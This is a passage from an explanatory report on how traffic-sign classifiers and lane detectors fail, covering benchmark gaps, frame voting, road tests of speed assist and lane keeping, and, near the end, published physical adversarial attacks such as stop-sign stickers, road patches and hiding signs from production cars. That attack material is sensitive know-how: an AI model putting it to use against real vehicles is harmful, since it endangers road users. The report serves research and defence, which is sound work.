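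ResNet50 misread 5.1 per cent of the GTSRB test images when its training excluded German signs, while Berghoff and colleagues' better network misread 1.0 per cent after training on GTSRB. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and ResNet50 had 454 labels to choose from, but the gap suggests that a benchmark score from one country may not hold in another.

CLIP is a broader network that learned to match images with text. It works here as a traffic-sign classifier because Zhao, Qi and colleagues trained it further on signs and limited it to the 454 class names. Without that further training, it was right on only 6.6 per cent of the images. It also needs over 600 times as much computation per image as MobileNetV3, which makes it harder to run in a car. Unlike the other networks, it can lose accuracy when the wording of the class names changes. One version's accuracy fell from 95.5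 to 67.4 per cent on the same images when the team replaced the plain class names with longer descriptions of the signs. Training with the longer descriptions removed the problem.

The figures for all test images may somewhat overstate accuracy. The split between training and test images keeps each image together with its altered copies, but different frames of the same physical sign can still appear in both sets unless the original datasets prevented it. The regional test avoids this problem by holding out entire datasets.

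### From still images to video

People who assemble datasets of still images usually discard the worst ones, but a car has to process whatever its camera records. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) measured the effect of this selection. They started from a dataset of Indian road signs at night, whose creators had taken the images from driving videos and dropped frames with severe glare or motion blur. Mishra and colleagues returned to the original videos and labelled every sign that was large and clear enough to make out in 50,732 frames.

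The tests covered three published systems, each of which had to find the signs as well as name them. On still images, the systems located and labelled between 84 and 90 per cent of the signs correctly. On video of dense city traffic, they managed between 63 and 73 per cent. The camera, roads and signs were the same in both tests, so bad frames in the video probably account for much of the difference. The system that was best at finding signs in still images came second on video, in both finding and labelling them.

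Mishra and colleagues also built their own system, Edge-TSR, which runs on a computer small enough to fit behind a dashboard. It correctly located and labelled 75.3 per cent of the signs in dense traffic, 68.6 per cent in rain and 62.1 per cent on unlit rural roads. On the unlit roads, the detector had more trouble finding signs than the classifier had labelling the ones it found. The system had trained on still images from the same recordings it was tested on, so it would probably do worse on new roads.

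The classifier's accuracy was 37.1 per cent on a fourth video, in which some signs had unusual shapes or lettering and others belonged to none of its 41 classes. It often gave signs outside those classes a wrong label with high confidence. Engineers can foresee this kind of failure when the list of labels is fixed, but they may not know which unlisted signs the car will pass.

Finally, they drove with the system for 26 kilometres in and around a city at night. It made 10,371 recognition decisions in 55 minutes. Their results from this drive cover speed and temperature, so they add little evidence about accuracy. The computer processed about 16 frames a second in the car, compared with 32 in the laboratory. The network runs on every third frame, so it can read a sign about five times a second.

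### Combining frames

Cars generally combine several frames before they display a limit, because a single frame can be blurred or badly lit. In Edge-TSR, a tracking program first groups the boxes from successive frames by sign. The system keeps the last five labels for each sign and takes the most common one. If that label has appeared at least three times, with a high enough average confidence score, the system locks it. It then changes the locked label only if a different one also appears at least three times and with clearly higher confidence.

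The benefit of voting depends on whether the errors in different frames are independent. Suppose a classifier misreads 2 per cent of frames, and the car takes a majority vote over 11 frames. The vote can be wrong only if at least six frames are wrong. For independent errors, the probability of this is

P = Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 11. That is about three wrong votes in 100 million signs. At the other extreme, whatever spoils one frame spoils all 11. The vote is then wrong for 2 per cent of signs, exactly as often as a single frame.

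Even a small share of errors shared across frames causes most of the vote's mistakes. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so snowy that the classifier misreads it in every frame, while errors on all other signs are independent from frame to frame. The vote will then be wrong for at least one sign in 1,000, about 37,000 times the rate for fully independent errors. Using more frames of the same signs will not bring the rate below one in 1,000.

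Electronic noise in the camera and blur from a single bump in the road cause nearly independent errors from frame to frame. Glare tends to affect most frames, because a low sun behind a sign stays there for most of the approach. Snow, dirt and stickers affect almost all frames, as do the deliberate alterations discussed in a later section. A branch in front of a sign falls in between, because the car's angle to it changes and the last few frames may be clear.

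Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that many of the errors in real video are shared between frames. Edge-TSR read 64.75 per cent of signs correctly without any memory of earlier frames, and 65.17 per cent when it voted over five frames. If the errors had been independent between frames, voting would have raised accuracy to about 76 per cent. Some of the errors were signs that the detector missed, which voting on labels cannot correct. Adding the locking rule raised accuracy to 75.33 per cent, possibly because bad frames come in runs longer than the five-frame memory and the system keeps a label locked during earlier, better frames.

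Locking a label can also preserve a mistake. When Mishra and colleagues let the system lock the first confident label, without counting votes, accuracy fell to 62.64 per cent, although the labels flickered less than with voting alone. The rules also don't improve every network. When the researchers added all of them, including a filter for small advertisements, to one of the published systems, its accuracy dropped from 72.9 to 67.0 per cent, partly because the filter relabelled 13.4 per cent of the boxes as unknown.

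Voting also needs time. At 71 km/h, the highest speed in the trial, Mishra and colleagues' car travelled about four metres between readings. A sign visible for 40 to 60 metres would be read 10 to 15 times, which is plenty for a lock. At 130 km/h, the same sign would be read only five to eight times, and a lorry hiding it for half the approach could leave too few readings for a lock.

### Speed limits in production cars

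The most extensive road evidence comes from intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current speed limit and warns of speeding. It finds the limit with a camera, a digital map or both. The EU has required it in every new car since July 2024. The UK's position is less clear. The trade press calls it mandatory there too, but the RAC, a British motoring organisation, said in *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* that it was not, although it expected manufacturers to leave it in.

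The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the test procedures and technical requirements for approving speed limit assist systems. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* describes a test drive of 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) on a mixture of roads, in which the car must show the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance and show each new limit within two seconds of passing the sign.

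In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published results from tests of three cars. Its engineers drove them for a little over 4,500 miles over more than three weeks. They calculated the share of the distance for which each car displayed the correct speed limit, as the EU test does. They also checked whether each car displayed the correct limit within two seconds of every change. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the scores for all three cars.

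| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |

The same car can get both scores because long stretches of road count for more in the score by distance. A 250-mile route might have 100 speed limits, of which 60 apply for 4 miles each and 40, in villages and outside schools, apply for a quarter of a mile each. A car that showed the right limit on every long stretch and the wrong one on every short stretch, including outside every school, would be wrong for 10 miles. It would score 96 per cent by distance, which passes the EU threshold, but only 60 per cent by limit change.

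The real scores give a rough idea of how long each car's errors lasted. If every error begins at a limit change, then

average length of an error / average distance between changes = share of distance wrong / share of changes wrong

This ratio is 8.7 / 25.7, or about a third, for the MG, about a sixth for the BMW and about a ninth for the Tesla. The Tesla made errors at nearly twice as many limit changes as the BMW, but its errors were shorter, so the two cars' error rates by distance are almost the same. Short errors may have occurred in short zones, or the car may have corrected itself at the next sign.

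A driver on a long motorway trip might care more about the score by distance. For a system that adjusts the car's speed to the limit, the score by limit change is more informative, because the car brakes or accelerates when the limit changes. Thatcham wants regulators to add the score by limit change to the approval test. According to Autocar, Euro NCAP, the independent body that awards safety ratings, is also expanding its road tests from 60 miles to around 1,200, in at least three European countries. Euro NCAP had rated the speed assistance of both the MG and the BMW's model series as adequate.

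### Wrong limits and misread signs

Thatcham scored the speed limit shown on the display, which can be wrong for at least four reasons. Only one of them is a wrong label from the classifier.

Some misreadings of signs have little to do with how well the network learned its classes. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that LED speed signs were a problem for the Tesla. These signs flash too fast for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure may catch some of the lights while they are off. If a sign refreshes 100 times a second, each cycle takes 10 milliseconds, and a one-millisecond exposure can miss the lit part entirely. The European Commission's *Catalogue of road signs* (2021), an annex to the EU regulation, requires variable signs to refresh at least 1,000 times a second so that cameras capture them correctly. This failure is foreseeable and has a clear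 trigger, but preventing it is partly up to whoever buys the signs.

A car may also rely on an outdated map. Al-Ani said that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data were worse. If a council lowers a limit from 40 to 30 and the map still has 40, the car can show 40 if its software gives the map priority over the camera, even though its classifier labelled the new sign correctly.

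In other cases, the classifier reads a sign correctly but the sign applies to other traffic. It may belong to a slip road beside the motorway or to a nearby car park, and many European lorries carry a round sticker showing their own top speed. A classifier that receives only the cropped sign cannot detect this, so other software has to work out which road the sign belongs to.

Finally, some signs imply a speed limit without showing a number. The EU catalogue includes such signs, as well as national limits that depend on the class of road. In Britain, a white disc with a black diagonal stripe means 60 mph for cars on a single carriageway and 70 mph on a dual carriageway. To determine the limit, the car must also identify the type of road, even if it classifies the sign correctly.

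The MG got 25.7 per cent of limit changes wrong, but its network's error rate cannot be worked out from that figure because of these causes. The weakest of the 19 networks tested on TS-1M misread 8.4 per cent of single images. If the MG's classifier is comparable, maps, missed signs and signs for other roads probably caused much of the 25.7 per cent. To check this, Thatcham would need the camera frames, the classifier's labels and the map data for each error.

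All three cars displayed limits that do not exist on British roads, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, an error that should be easy to prevent. Some of the low figures may have been correct readings of signs on private land. In Awan (2026), *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Al-Ani recommends that the software filter out any value that is not a recognised limit in the country. This filter would miss most of the Tesla's errors, which were usually 10 mph too high or too low, because a wrong reading such as 40 instead of 30 is still a legal British limit. The BMW made the fewest errors, but its wrong limits were much further from the correct ones, so a car that brakes or accelerates in response could change speed more sharply.

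## How do lane detectors err?

A lane error can arise when the network detects the lines in the image, or when the network or other software calculates where they lie on the road. The error's effect on the car depends on its size, how far ahead it occurs and how long it lasts.

### Four kinds of network

*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) divides lane detectors into four types, which tend to err in different ways.

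Segmentation networks label every pixel as line or background, and other software joins the labelled pixels into curves. The top three entries in the 2017 TuSimple challenge, whose dataset became the standard benchmark, all worked this way. So did the detector in a Tesla Model S that security researchers reverse-engineered. Nothing in such a network forces the labelled pixels to form a smooth line, so a patch of glare can leave a gap or a kink.

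Row-wise networks pick one position per lane line in each of a fixed set of image rows. This takes much less computation than classifying every pixel. UltraFast, a row-wise network, can process more than 300 frames a second, compared with 75 for a segmentation network that scores slightly higher on the TuSimple benchmark.

Curve-fitting networks return the coefficients of a curve directly. The output is always smooth, but one wrong coefficient displaces the whole line. Sato and Chen also cite earlier work that found these networks biased towards straight lines because most lines in the training images are straight. On a bend, such a network would tend to place the line too far outside, so an engineer could at least foresee the direction of the error.

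Anchor-based networks start from a large set of straight candidate lines, choose the ones that fit best and shift their points sideways at each image row. This design builds in the assumption that lanes are mostly straight.

### From pixels to metres

Suppose a camera is h metres above a flat road and points straight ahead. A spot on the road x metres ahead and y metres to the left appears v = f × h / x pixels below the horizon and u = f × y / x pixels left of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. Rearranging gives its position on the road:

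x = f × h / v  and  y = u × x / f

The camera from the previous section has an f of about 2,000. If it is mounted 1.4 metres above the road, a line point 70 pixels below the horizon and 88 pixels left of the image centre is 40 metres ahead of the camera and 1.76 metres to its left.

According to the formula for y, a sideways error of a fixed number of pixels corresponds to an error on the road that grows in proportion to distance. The length of road that one row of pixels covers grows with the square of the distance.

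| Distance ahead | Pixels below the horizon | Sideways error from 5 pixels | Road covered by one row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 280 | 2.5 cm | 4 cm |
| 20 m | 140 | 5 cm | 14 cm |
| 40 m | 70 | 10 cm | 57 cm |
| 80 m | 35 | 20 cm | 2.3 m |

The lateral offset depends mainly on the nearest points, where errors are small, while heading and curvature depend more on distant points. If a detector places the nearest points correctly but is 20 pixels off at 40 metres, the line there is off by 40 centimetres. The fitted curve may then represent a straight road as a bend with a radius of 2,000 metres (the curvature is 2c₂, where c₂ = 0.4 / 40²).

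*Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) describes a controller that does not rely on the network for the road's curvature. It takes only the lateral offset and heading from the camera, treats the curvature as an unknown disturbance, and estimates it from the difference between the car's expected and measured positions.

The formulas also need the correct camera tilt. If the car brakes and its nose dips by half a degree, the road moves up in the image. If a lane line is 1.75 metres to the side at a point 30 metres ahead, software that still uses the old tilt will place it 2.15 metres to the side. When both lines are visible and the car is in the middle of the lane, the errors for the two lines cancel in the calculation of the lane's centre. When only one line is visible, the calculated centre at that distance is 40 centimetres off,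 even though the network has marked every pixel correctly. Sato and Chen had to set up this projection separately for each of their recordings, because the camera's position and the slope of the ground varied.

### Errors over time

A controller receives a new lane estimate many times a second, so the pattern of errors over time matters as much as their size.

A steady bias keeps the same size and direction over many frames, so averaging over them does not reduce it. The bias can come from a camera mounted slightly askew or from a tar seam like the one described earlier.

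Jitter varies from frame to frame, so averaging frames can reduce it. If the errors are independent and typically 10 centimetres, averaging nine frames reduces them to about 3.3 centimetres (10 / √9). But the average is about four frames out of date, or 0.13 seconds at 30 frames a second, which adds to the delay from exposing the image and running the network. If a car is drifting sideways at 0.3 metres per second and the estimate is 0.2 seconds old, the car has drifted 6 centimetres past its estimated position.

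The network may also return only one of the two lines. Software can still calculate the lane's centre from the remaining line and the last known lane width, but the result will be wrong if the width changes, as it does at an exit.

In other cases, the network switches to a wrong line, such as a seam, an old marking or the edge of the next lane. The output looks normal and may stay wrong for many frames. A check on the lane width catches some of these errors. If the network follows a seam half a metre inside the left line, the lane seems to shrink from 3.5 to 3 metres and its calculated centre moves 25 centimetres to the right. But in roadworks, the network may switch to an old pair of lines a metre to one side of the new pair. The width is then unchanged, so the check misses the error. If the network follows the right-hand line into an exit, the line curves away gradually, so a check for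 sudden changes may miss the error too.

### Scores on lane benchmarks

TuSimple's test set has 2,782 one-second clips, and only the last frame of each has labelled lane lines. Predicted points are checked at a series of image rows, and a point counts as correct if it is within 20 pixels of the true line. Accuracy is the share of correct points. A second score, F1, combines the share of reported lines that are real with the share of real lines that the network finds. A line counts as found if more than 85 per cent of its points are correct.

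The best detectors have had little room to improve on TuSimple for years. SCNN, a segmentation network from 2018, was already 96.5 per cent accurate, and *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy above 97 per cent for current detectors. CULane, a dataset with more traffic, darkness and missing paint, is harder. CLRNet, a 2022 network by Tu Zheng and colleagues, had an overall F1 score of about 80 per cent on CULane. It scored about 94 per cent on ordinary scenes, 75 per cent at night and 55 per cent where no lines were painted and people had to infer their positions.

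A pixel tolerance does not correspond to any fixed distance on the road. TuSimple's images are 1,280 pixels wide, so a camera with the same viewing angle as before would have a focal length f of about 1,340 pixels. A detector that placed every point 19 pixels too far to the right would be 100 per cent accurate, but its heading error of 0.8 degrees would put the line 57 centimetres off at 40 metres. A detector that placed the whole line 30 centimetres to one side, parallel to the true one, would fail at every row closer than about 20 metres, and most rows are that close.

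The score also gives every line equal weight. Sato and Chen point out that missing the far edge of the next lane counts as much as missing the edge of the car's own lane, although only the second error is likely to make the car steer wrongly.

### Accuracy and driving

To test how well the benchmark predicts driving, Sato and Chen used four detectors to steer a simulated car. They took 100 one-second clips from recordings of human driving at more than 48 km/h and labelled the lane lines by hand. In each frame, the detector located the lines and openpilot's controller chose a steering angle. A simple model of the car then calculated its new position, and software warped the recorded image to match. For each clip, Sato and Chen measured the car's largest distance from the lane's centre.

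They repeated the test after training the detectors further on 100 other clips from the same recordings.

| Detector | Accuracy | Average largest deviation | Accuracy after further training | Deviation after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (segmentation) | 93% | 0.21 m | 93% | 0.20 m |
| UltraFast (row-wise) | 92% | 0.18 m | 92% | 0.18 m |
| PolyLaneNet (curve-fitting) | 78% | 0.20 m | 93% | 0.13 m |
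| LaneATT (anchor-based) | 89% | 0.21 m | 93% | 0.14 m |

Accuracy was a poor guide to which detector would keep the car closer to the centre. In the first test, PolyLaneNet was 15 percentage points less accurate than SCNN but kept the car slightly closer to the centre. After further training, the detectors were almost equally accurate, yet the car strayed about 50 per cent further with SCNN than with PolyLaneNet.

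Sato and Chen go further and suggest that work on improving the benchmark score may have made driving worse, but the correlations they cite don't support this. For each detector, accuracy and deviation had a correlation of between −0.57 and −0.65 across the 100 clips. Deviation is an error, so a negative correlation means that the car tended to stay closer to the centre in clips where the detector was more accurate. Accuracy therefore helped somewhat in predicting which clips would be difficult for a given detector, although it was a poor guide to which detector would steer best.

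The 3-centimetre spread in the first test is also small. One second is too short for a steady bias to have its full effect, so the differences could grow or shrink in longer drives.

Measuring the error in metres on the road solves only part of the problem. When Sato and Chen did this, the correlation with deviation averaged 0.41. Distant points had the largest errors but little influence on the steering. The correlation rose to 0.59 with a score that moves the simulated car according to one frame's output and then has it follow the true lane centre. Some of that increase comes from the score using the same controller and car model as the full test.

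*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a similar gap in networks that plan a path directly from camera images. The distance between the planned path and a human driver's path did not reliably predict how well the networks drove in a simulator (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). NAVSIM's score, which measures the planned path by criteria such as collisions and progress, predicted simulator performance much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight networks. These networks aren't lane detectors, so the result supports Sato and Chen's argument only by analogy.

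Later scores take more of the driving situation into account. In *LSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) argue that lane detection still lacks adequate safety metrics, and propose one that considers road type, lane width, detection range and speed. *EPSM* (2025) adapts it by comparing the average sideways error with a threshold that depends on the widths of the lane and the car. It also considers how fast a collision would be if the detected lane extended into oncoming traffic. But the average sideways error gives near and far points equal weight, the weakness Sato and Chen found in their own measure in metres.

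Errors in metres can be large even for recent networks. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested LaneSegNet, which maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. Within 25 metres of the car, the average distance between predicted and true lines was 0.50 metres over 4,439 frames. The average for a single frame exceeded 0.3 metres in 80 per cent of frames and 0.75 metres in 14 per cent. Some of this distance reflects errors in where a line begins or ends, and a simple lane detector has an easier task. But the average excludes lanes that LaneSegNet missed completely.

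### Lane keeping in production cars

The largest public source of evidence on production cars is OpenLKA, a dataset of 389.1 hours of driving in 62 car models. Wang and colleagues collected 323 of those hours in Florida, where three drivers used lane-keeping assistance as much as they safely could in rented cars of 19 models. Volunteers around the world contributed the rest. A device on the windscreen filmed the road and recorded the car's internal messages, including steering data and, in some models, whether the car had detected the lane lines.

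The device also ran openpilot's network, without letting it steer, to estimate where the car was in its lane. To check these estimates, Wang and colleagues confirmed that the estimated lane width stayed close to 3.35 metres and that changes in the estimated position matched the car's measured sideways speed. Neither check would reveal a constant error that shifted both lines equally. Openpilot also has to detect the same painted lines as the car's own camera, so its estimates are probably least reliable where the car has most trouble.

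Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, found that the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the lane's centre on fairly straight roads with clear lines. That figure is somewhat too favourable, because the team had selected some of the drives for good centring.

The largest perception error described in detail occurred on pale concrete with white lines. The car moved 0.4 metres to the right of the lane's centre and then 0.8 metres to the left of it while a lorry was passing on the left, and the driver had to take over. In a lane 3.35 metres wide, a centred car 1.8 metres wide has less than 0.8 metres on each side, so it would have reached the line.

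Some cars had trouble at merges and exits because a lane line disappears or leads elsewhere. At a merge where the right-hand side of the road changed, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 0.4 metres to the left, and its lane keeping then switched off. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred at an exit. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Ford follows the left line when the right one changes. This is plausible but only a guess, because it rests on one example of each car, on different stretches of road. It also concerns the planning software more than the lane detector.

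Some large deviations came from steering rather than perception. The same Hyundai model ended up 1.2 metres right of centre on a sharp left bend, which Wang and colleagues attribute to limits on how hard and how fast the system may turn the wheel. The effect was much smaller on most bends. According to their fitted line, a bend with a radius of 100 metres shifts the car about 8 centimetres towards the outside, compared with its position on a straight road.

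### Marking contrast, wear and rain

In OpenLKA, poor visibility of the lane or road accounts for more than 60 per cent of the times lane keeping switched off. Worn lines and low contrast between paint and road surface were among the most common causes. The 60 per cent figure is a share of failures, so it doesn't give the risk on any particular road. If cars also spent that share of their time on roads with poor visibility, the figure would mean that visibility made no difference.

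Controlled tests provide better evidence of what causes errors. In 2021, Re and colleagues tested commercial lane departure warning systems on an instrumented road and found that detection was affected by rain, the markings' contrast and how much light they reflected back.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, measured how often lane detection becomes difficult under different conditions. They analysed 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers, taken from OpenLKA's subset of difficult drives. Openpilot's confidence score for the lane lines fell below 0.5 in 8 per cent of seconds with clear markings, 13 per cent with faded ones, 18 per cent with low-contrast ones and 24 per cent with covered ones.

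These differences shrank when Yang and colleagues allowed for speed, curvature, traffic and other conditions. The odds of low confidence were still 1.31 times as high for faded and low-contrast markings as for clear ones, while covered markings no longer looked worse than clear ones. Neither result was statistically significant. Part of the effect may have been hidden because Wang and colleagues had included a drive in this part of the dataset only if the car strayed from the centre or lane keeping switched off, which left out the many trouble-free drives on clear markings.

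Speed was much more clearly associated with confidence. The odds of low confidence were 85 per cent lower when the car drove about 30 km/h faster. Fast roads tend to be straighter and have fewer junctions, where lines break off or leave the camera's view. But Wang and colleagues found that lane keeping as a whole became less reliable above about 98 km/h. Both results can be correct, because a car on a fast road may detect the lines more often but travel further before it can correct an error.

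The odds that a car reported losing the lane were 2.6 times as high on wet roads as on dry ones, but this estimate is so imprecise that rain could have made no difference or a very large one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 10.3).

### Differences between makes

The same paint had different effects on different manufacturers' cars. Yang and colleagues compared how often the cars reported not detecting the lane. These reports can be wrong, but the recordings contain no other evidence of what the cars detected.

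The share of seconds with such a report was higher on faded markings than on clear ones for Hyundai (23 per cent compared with 14) and Honda (9 per cent compared with 5). For Toyota and Lexus it was lower (21 per cent compared with 31), although this difference was only borderline significant. On covered markings, the share rose to 55 per cent for Toyota and Lexus and fell for Honda. The Honda results come from a single model, and each make was driven on different roads, so these figures can't be used to rank the makes.

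### Errors that follow from the road

Road authorities can measure the contrast and wear of lane markings and the curvature of the road, and maps can include merges and exits. Engineers can therefore use these conditions to identify in advance where lane errors are more likely. Errors are easiest to predict on sharp bends, because the car drifts towards the outside by an amount that depends on its speed, the bend's radius and the steering limits, even if the lane detector works perfectly.

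Contrast and wear predict individual errors much less reliably. Openpilot's confidence was adequate in 82 per cent of seconds on low-contrast markings and inadequate in 8 per cent of seconds on clear ones. The direction of an error can be just as hard to predict. On the pale concrete road, the same condition was followed by a deviation to the right and then by a larger one to the left.

Jumps to a wrong line are even harder to predict. Tar seams, shadows and half-removed markings can cause a jump, but surveys of paint quality do not normally record where these features are, and shadows move during the day. Whether a particular seam misleads a detector also depends on the network and its training images.

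A survey of the road would in any case have to be interpreted separately for each car. Yang and colleagues built a statistical model to distinguish the seconds in which a car reported losing the lane from those in which it did not. Using only the vehicle's identity, the model scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding data on the markings, light, road surface, traffic, speed and curvature raised the score only to 0.80.

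## What can deliberately altered signs and road surfaces do to the output?

A carefully chosen alteration can make a traffic-sign classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, or make a lane detector report a straight lane as curved, even if the network is accurate on ordinary images. Researchers have shown this repeatedly on networks whose weights they knew. They have mostly failed to hide real signs from production cars, but in tests on two brands, the cars nearly always accepted a false sign.

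### The worst case and the average case

Let x be an image with true label y, and let δ be a change to its pixel values in which no value moves by more than ε. If L is the loss, the worst case within that limit is

max L(f(x + δ, w), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

For random noise of the same size, an average replaces the maximum:

E[L(f(x + δ, w), y)], where each δᵢ is +ε or −ε with equal probability

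Testing on noisy images estimates the average effect on the output. The maximum effect can be far larger, because it may depend on one rare combination of changes that random sampling would almost never produce.

Suppose a classifier takes in 6,912 pixel values and gives an image's true label a raw score 4 higher than the runner-up's. Suppose also that moving any one pixel value by 2 levels out of 255 raises or lowers this lead by 0.001, depending on the direction. If every value moves in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the lead typically changes by about 0.001 × √6,912, or 0.08. If someone chooses the harmful direction for every value, the lead falls by 0.001 × 6,912, or 6.9, which is enough to change the label. The chosen change affects the lead 83 times as much as typical random noise of the same size, and a person would probably notice neither.

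Real networks are less regular than this, but the tests by Berghoff and colleagues fit the pattern. Their more accurate network withstood random grain on nearly all images, but it withstood a small, deliberately chosen change to every pixel on almost none. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of change may have differed in size. Failing to find a harmful change doesn't show that none exists. Showing that would take a certificate of the kind discussed in the next section.

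Altering a real sign is harder than altering an image file. The same alteration has to work from many distances and angles, and the camera has to register it. Researchers therefore usually make large, visible changes to part of a sign instead of tiny changes to every pixel.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known demonstration is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017; presented at a conference in 2018). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make each of two classifiers output one particular wrong label. They photographed the sign from 15 positions and filmed it from a car driving at up to 20 mph.

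| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Intended wrong label | Success in photographs | Success in video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | 91% | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs, with American stop signs | 95.7% | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Without stickers, the first classifier labelled the stop sign correctly in every photograph and frame. Voting over several frames would not have helped with the altered sign, because most frames had the same wrong label. Confidence scores were not a reliable warning either, because the second classifier gave the wrong label "80" a score of at least 0.98 in five of the 15 photographs.

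Eykholt and colleagues tested their attack under favourable conditions, knowing the weights of both classifiers and cropping every image by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the first classifier gave the intended label in only 70 per cent of images, but still gave a wrong label of some kind in 90 per cent. For the second classifier, the figures were 60 and 100 per cent.

A car also has to find the sign in the full frame. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that altered signs did not fool the networks that do this, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to fool one of them.

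### Patches on the road

Attacking a lane detector is difficult because an error in a single frame has almost no effect on the car. In openpilot, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, so an error in one frame at 72 km/h would move the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. An alteration has to cause errors in many consecutive frames, while the car's movement keeps changing the camera's view.

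*Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reported preliminary results in which patches resembling dirt on the road took openpilot out of its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds. The full study, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), covered 80 scenarios based on recordings of real driving. It counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, its figure for an average driver's reaction time. At least 97.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average.

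In these scenarios, software added the patches to the recorded images. Sato and colleagues then tested parts of the attack physically by printing a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and filming them with openpilot's camera. With the patch, the system output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the intended 23.4 degrees. Without the patch, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right.

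In a test on a real Toyota Camry, researchers fed the false lane lines directly into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The lane departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same false lines. The car's separate emergency braking never activated, and its collision warning sounded in only five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

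The study therefore supports each step of the attack but did not test a real car driving over a real patch. It also covers only openpilot, whose design and weights are public. When Sato and colleagues tried patches made for one version of openpilot's lane network on other versions, the attack still worked 63 per cent of the time on average, so a software update won't necessarily remove the weakness.

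### Hiding signs from production cars

Outsiders usually don't know the weights of a production car's networks, but they can design an alteration that fools a similar network and hope that it also works on the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success of this kind against a commercial sign-recognition system, but it did not establish how many other cars were vulnerable.

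In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They used each of three published methods for hiding signs, including one by Eykholt's group, to make alterations for two different networks. They tried these on stop signs and 25 mph signs, depending on which signs each car could recognise, and ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

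Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.7 per cent). In the original papers, alterations made for one network had an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when tried on another. The two combinations that worked involved stop signs and the same car, and succeeded in all three runs. None of the six alterations to the speed-limit sign worked on that car.

Three runs are too few to show that any one combination is harmless. An alteration that works 60 per cent of the time would still fail all three runs about 6 per cent of the time. But all 84 runs of the other 28 combinations failed, so their average success rate is probably only a few per cent.

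### Signs that cars remember

Wang and colleagues suspect that memory helped protect the cars. They showed a sign to each stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four car models treated the sign as present even after 60 seconds. These cars seem to store a sign's type and position until they pass it, whereas ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds.

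Such a memory makes hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let fⱼ be the probability that the attack succeeds in stretch j. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed in every stretch. A false sign has to be recognised in only one:

P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

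If an attack succeeds half the time in each of five stretches of the approach, a real sign has a 3 per cent chance of staying hidden throughout, and a false sign has a 97 per cent chance of appearing at least once. On a network whose weights were known, the method from Eykholt's group hid a stop sign in an average of 56.8 per cent of frames. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would hide the sign for the whole approach only 6.6 per cent of the time, largely because it worked in just 10 per cent of frames taken 5 to 10 metres from the sign.

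The formulas assume that the stretches are independent, but an alteration that works in one stretch is probably more likely to work in the next, since the sign and the light are the same. Hiding a sign would then be easier than the formulas imply, and inventing one would be harder.

Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks, because the one model without such a memory resisted all six alterations. The only model that was fooled had such a memory.

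The low speed of the tests, 8 km/h, may also have made the figure of 6.7 per cent too low for normal driving. If a car can recognise a sign from 45 metres and needs one second to store it, it has about 20 chances at 8 km/h but only three at 56 km/h. An alteration that succeeds 90 per cent of the time in each one-second stretch would hide the sign in 12 per cent of approaches at the lower speed and 73 per cent at the higher one.

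### False signs on production cars

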